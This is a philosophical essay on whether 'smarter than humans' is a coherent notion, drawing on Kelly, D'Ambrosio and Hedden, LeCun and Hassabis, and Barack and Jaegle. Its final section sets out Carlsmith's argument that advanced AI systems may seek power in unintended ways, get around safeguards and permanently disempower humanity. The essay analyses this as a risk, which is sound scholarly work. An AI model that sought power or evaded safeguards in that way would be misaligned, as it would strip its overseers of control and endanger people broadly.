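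He challenges readers to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, by intelligence. He writes that no evidence supports any such ranking, and that a squirrel is better than a person at remembering where it buried its acorns.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to size. The paper is an April Fools' joke that offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. According to one, "human-level largeness" could refer to a person's height, volume or weight, or the logarithm of girth times the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures and nobody specifies which one they mean, so predictions of larger-than-human machines are supposedly meaningless. Garfinkel and colleagues concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed people "in narrow dimensions". Kelly's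 essay came out a few weeks later, so he was not the joke's direct target, but he had made similar arguments since at least 2015.

The joke works because a lorry is larger than a person. Size has many dimensions, but the lorry is ahead on all the ones anybody cares about. Carlsmith (2021) makes the same point about houses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Many things make a house good to live in, but a mansion can still be better than a shack. Kelly's fourth step therefore doesn't follow from the others.

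Kelly himself also compares whole minds by their breadth, without assuming a single ladder of intelligence. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), he grants that human minds can solve more kinds of problems than the other minds people have met.

But size differs from intelligence in ways that favour Kelly. The dimensions of size tend to rise together for geometrical reasons. If we double an object's length in every direction, its surface area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, as does its weight if the material stays the same. Nothing comparable guarantees that a mind with a better memory is also more persuasive. People also largely agree on what the dimensions of size are, while the list of mental abilities has no obvious end. The parody therefore refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it gives no reason to expect that any machine will be ahead in enough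 respects to deserve the description.

Kelly also argues that no single entity will be better than people at everything people do, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Engineers always face trade-offs, he says, so a mind that does everything cannot match specialised minds at their own jobs.

This is a prediction, and it only makes sense if people can tell what would count as doing everything better. It is also weaker than it looks, because trade-offs limit what a designer can do with given resources, and machines may have far more resources than a brain. A lorry's designers have to trade speed against load, but the lorry still goes faster than a cyclist and carries more. Similarly, a machine can surpass people while losing to other machines. Whether the prediction holds also depends a lot on what counts as one machine. Kelly accepts that machines as a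 class outdo people physically, and Carlsmith is willing to count many smaller AI systems working together as one system.

Kelly has a stronger objection to claims about *how much* smarter machines will become. We only need an order to say that one mind is smarter than another, but we need a scale with a meaningful zero to say that it is twice as smart, or that machine intelligence doubles every few years. Kelly looked for a measure of AI performance that doubled at regular intervals and found none. METR reported one in 2025, a "time horizon" that had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, not their intelligence.

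### Healthier, more athletic, more intelligent

Ordinary words such as "healthy" raise the same problem as "intelligent". Health depends on the heart, muscles, bones, freedom from disease and other things, yet nobody thinks "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is meaningless. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) explains how such sentences can be true.

In their account, a comparison depends on an *aggregation function*, a rule that combines results on the separate dimensions into one overall order. Usually several rules are *admissible*, meaning that they are consistent with both the word's meaning and the conversation. "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is determinately true if it is true under every admissible rule, determinately false if it is false under every one, and neither if the rules disagree.

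Suppose we compare three imaginary machines with a person on three abilities, and allow any weighting that gives each ability at least 20%.

| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Handling objects | Average with equal weights | Average with 60% on handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine A | 90 | 70 | 55 | 72 | 65 |
| Machine B | 95 | 80 | 30 | 68 | 53 |
| Machine C | 95 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |

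Machine A is ahead of the person on everything. Machine B is worse than the person at handling objects, but it leads even under the weights that suit it least, so it is determinately smarter than the person. There is no determinate answer to whether machine C is smarter than the person. We can therefore rank A and B above the person even if we can't rank every pair and no single set of weights is correct.

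Machine A comes out ahead whichever weights are allowed, but the result for B depends on them. A carpenter who gave handling objects 70% and the other two abilities 15% each would put the person ahead of B, by 50 to 47. Kelly could say that people have no agreed limits on the weights for minds, but that would be a reason to argue about the limits.

The account also suggests why nobody may be able to say exactly when machines overtake people. D'Ambrosio and Hedden imagine a series of Suzys, all with slightly worse muscles and bones than Bill, but each with a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first Suzy is not as healthy as Bill and the last one is, but no particular Suzy seems to be the first who is. If developers improved machine C's handling of objects one point at a time, it would lead under all the admissible weights once it reached 39. But the 20% limit was a rough choice,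 and with a slightly different limit the machine would pass the person a little earlier or later.

If all of Arrow's conditions for a reasonable voting rule applied to the dimensions of health, no rule for combining them into an overall ranking would be admissible. We could say that Suzy is healthier than Bill in some respect, but never that she is healthier overall. Kelly believes more or less the same about intelligence. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this conclusion implausible for most adjectives with several dimensions, because people use them successfully. That is a good reply for "healthy", and for "intelligent" when we talk about other people. It is less convincing for machines, because people have had little practice comparing themselves with things whose abilities are so uneven.

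How we can measure each ability also matters. We can measure in seconds how long somebody takes to solve an equation, but we may only be able to rank people's essays from best to worst. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss concepts that combine dimensions measured on such different types of scale. They draw on a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that some plausible requirements for combining these scales contradict one another. The scores out of 100 in the table hide this problem.

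Another of D'Ambrosio and Hedden's examples may be more useful to pluralists. Agility may count for less in judging how athletic a horse is than in judging how athletic a basketball player is. If so, a horse and a player with identical scores for speed, agility and endurance could still differ in athleticism. If intelligence works like this, we could never tell from scores alone whether a machine is smarter than a person, because we would also need to know how much each ability counts in a machine.

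We can call one thing healthier than another without believing in some extra ingredient called health. In *Multidimensional Properties*, Michels (2025) makes a partial case that we can explain properties such as health and beauty in terms of notions we already have. If the same is true of intelligence, someone could rank machine B above a person and still reject the realist's claim that intelligence is a single capacity.

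### Readings of "superhuman"

Definitions of superhuman AI differ in what they compare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Carlsmith notes that "human-level AI" can mean a system that does anything a given human can do, and that it is often unclear whether this human is average, the best, or anybody at all.

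| A machine is superhuman if it | What people have to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| beats people at every task on a list | results within each task | a single failure is enough to disqualify it |
| has a higher weighted score | results across tasks | other weights may reverse the verdict |
| does most valuable work better and more cheaply | quality and cost, with wages or prices as weights | prices depend on the market as well as on the work |
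| wins conflicts with people | who gets their way | weapons, numbers and luck also decide conflicts |

Beating people at every task on a list comes closest to Bostrom's definition and needs no common scale. But a system that falls short on a single task fails this test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, and argue that such mistakes alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, but someone then has to decide how many domains there are and which may be exceptions.

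The word "most" is ambiguous even in the economic reading, which seems to offer ready-made weights. Suppose a machine does 70 out of 100 jobs better and more cheaply than people, but those jobs account for only 40% of all wages. It outperforms people at most kinds of work, but at less than half of the work by value. The weights also change as machines improve. Companies once paid people to do arithmetic all day, but this work lost nearly all its market value because machines became so good at it. Weighting tasks by today's wages would therefore give a pocket calculator hardly any credit.

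If the worry is who will control the future, the most important meaning of "smarter than humans" is able to win conflicts with them, but winning conflicts is a poor guide to intelligence. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, but Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent than mice. A single uneducated person without tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People owe much of their power to culture, technology and their ability to work together in large groups.

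Which meaning of "smarter than humans" to use depends on why we are asking. An employer needs to know how well a system does particular jobs and what it costs, while a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether the system can break into its computers. Neither needs to know whether the system is smarter than humans overall.

### Are humans general?

A person could also reject "smarter than humans" as a goal because human intelligence is not general. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that general intelligence doesn't exist, because people are specialists too. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence.

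Hassabis accepted that a finite system has to specialise to some degree, since no method is best for every problem. But he compared the brain to a Turing machine with enough time and memory, and pointed out that people invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, because he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level". He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything a computer can, but said that for most problems this would be hopelessly inefficient. He supported this with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each is either on or off, a simple visual task is a rule that gives a yes or no to every possible pattern. With *n* fibres there are 2ⁿ patterns, and so

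2^(2ⁿ)

possible rules. Two fibres have 4 patterns and 16 rules, and three have 8 patterns and 256 rules. With a million fibres, we would need 2 to the power of a million bits to write down a typical rule. LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can carry out only a vanishingly small share of the rules.

The calculation is correct, but it would apply to any machine. Even with 52 fibres, a typical rule would take more bits to write down than LeCun allows for a whole brain, and with a million fibres it would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. If being general meant being able to carry out most of these rules, nothing could be general, and the word would not distinguish a person from a chess program. Hassabis plainly means something weaker. But his appeal to unlimited time and memory is not enough to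 support his claim, because it would make a person and a very slow computer equally general. Kelly had made a similar objection years earlier, writing that universal computation ignores time and that real time often makes the difference between life and death.

Garfinkel and colleagues joke that no machine could ever be larger than humans, because humans have "universal largeness". They can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, so there is no limit to how tall they can become. The joke shows what goes wrong when people infer too much from universality. Hassabis doesn't draw the corresponding conclusion about intelligence, but others might.

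LeCun's view also allows for machines that are smarter than people. In their 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as a goal for AI. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and could also acquire skills that people lack. The term drops the word "general", but someone still has to decide which human activities are important, which is the problem of weights again.

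### Barack and Jaegle on AGI

Barack and Jaegle make the stronger claim that AGI "in the strict sense" is impossible. Because they tie intelligence to an agent's context, they deny that there is any disposition to perform tasks in general. A test with hundreds of tasks only measures how well an agent does on that test in those conditions.

The obvious objection is that somebody might build a system that is better than the smartest human at every task people now do. Barack and Jaegle reply that such a system would need technology, infrastructure and a culture that do not exist today, so it would exist only in a later context. People in that context would have the system as part of it, much as people today have calculators. To show that the machine is smarter, we would have to compare it with people who lack it, and Barack and Jaegle consider that comparison uncharitable.

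This is a fair warning about some comparisons. A student with a calculator, for example, is taking a different exam from a student without one. But the reply gives no reason to think the system would be impossible to build. If it existed, researchers in *C′* could give the same tasks to people working alone, to the system working alone, and to people working with the system. The context would otherwise be the same for all three.

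The reply also resembles another of Garfinkel and colleagues' proofs, that no machine can be larger than the same machine and a human together. This is true of size, because adding a person always adds volume, but it does not always improve performance. A chess player who often overrules a much stronger program will usually make its play worse. If people with the system did no better than the system alone, it would be odd to credit the people with the results on the grounds that the system was part of their context.

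The remaining impossibility claim is fairly modest. Barack and Jaegle say a truly general AGI is incoherent unless one qualifies "general", but they allow comparisons on stated tasks. A machine could therefore outperform every human at every task on a very long list without being an AGI in their strict sense.

### Views of intelligence and views of risk

Oldenburg and colleagues think that people's views of intelligence affect which dangers they see in AI. In their account, realists worry most about a superintelligence that surpasses people on one general scale and pursues its goals in every field, and they want legal rules for AI with strong general capabilities. Pluralists worry about separate harms that already exist, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and they want legal rules for each application.

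If this link were logical, a pluralist could not consistently fear that AI will take control from humans. Carlsmith's argument is a good test, because it is about exactly that danger. Carlsmith writes that very little rests on the word "intelligence" and invites readers to substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He then sets out six premises about the period up to 2070. The percentages are the probabilities he gave them in 2021, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true:

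1. People will be able to build, at an acceptable cost, AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over humans (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
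4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
5. This will go so far that practically all humans permanently lose power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

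In Carlsmith's argument, "advanced capabilities" means outperforming the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith says this does not require AGI or superintelligence. None of the premises refers to a single scale of intelligence, so a pluralist who thinks that hacking and persuasion have nothing in common can accept them all.

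A realist can also reject the argument. They may believe that intelligence is one capacity and that machines will have more of it than people, but expect the machines to be easy to control. They could also accept the view in Kelly's essay that people overrate what thinking alone can achieve, since nobody, however clever, can find out how cells age without long experiments. If so, even a machine far above humans on a single scale might gain power slowly.

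Views of intelligence can still affect how likely the premises seem. If all abilities depend on one capacity, a system that becomes excellent at research will probably become good at strategy and persuasion too. If abilities are separate, companies may do better with specialised systems, which Carlsmith lists as one reason an automated economy might make little use of systems that plan and understand power. But these views may have a limited effect on the overall probability. If a realist were certain of the first premise and agreed with Carlsmith about the rest, it would rise from about 5% to about 8%. The third and fifth premises, which are about controlling AI and correcting failures, leave much more room for disagreement.

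Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists talk about danger to others, efficiency and innovativeness instead of intelligence. These properties also fit Carlsmith's worry rather well. "This system is dangerous to humans" is the kind of statement they recommend. Danger alone would not separate AI from nuclear waste, which is also dangerous but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. Innovativeness helps to distinguish them, because a system that finds new ways around each safeguard is much harder to contain. Efficiency matters too, because if the system needs few resources to do this, there may soon be many copies of it. Pluralists might have another reason to worry, since tests built around human abilities could miss a dangerous ability that people do not have.

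The link therefore seems to be mostly sociological. Researchers who read the same papers and work in the same groups may pick up a view of intelligence and a view of risk together. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that many researchers take both kinds of risk seriously. They support the link with examples of published work rather than a count of who believes what. One example, the European Union's AI Act, only partly fits. They cite it as pluralist because it sorts AI systems by how people use them, but it also has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and it presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever the model is for.
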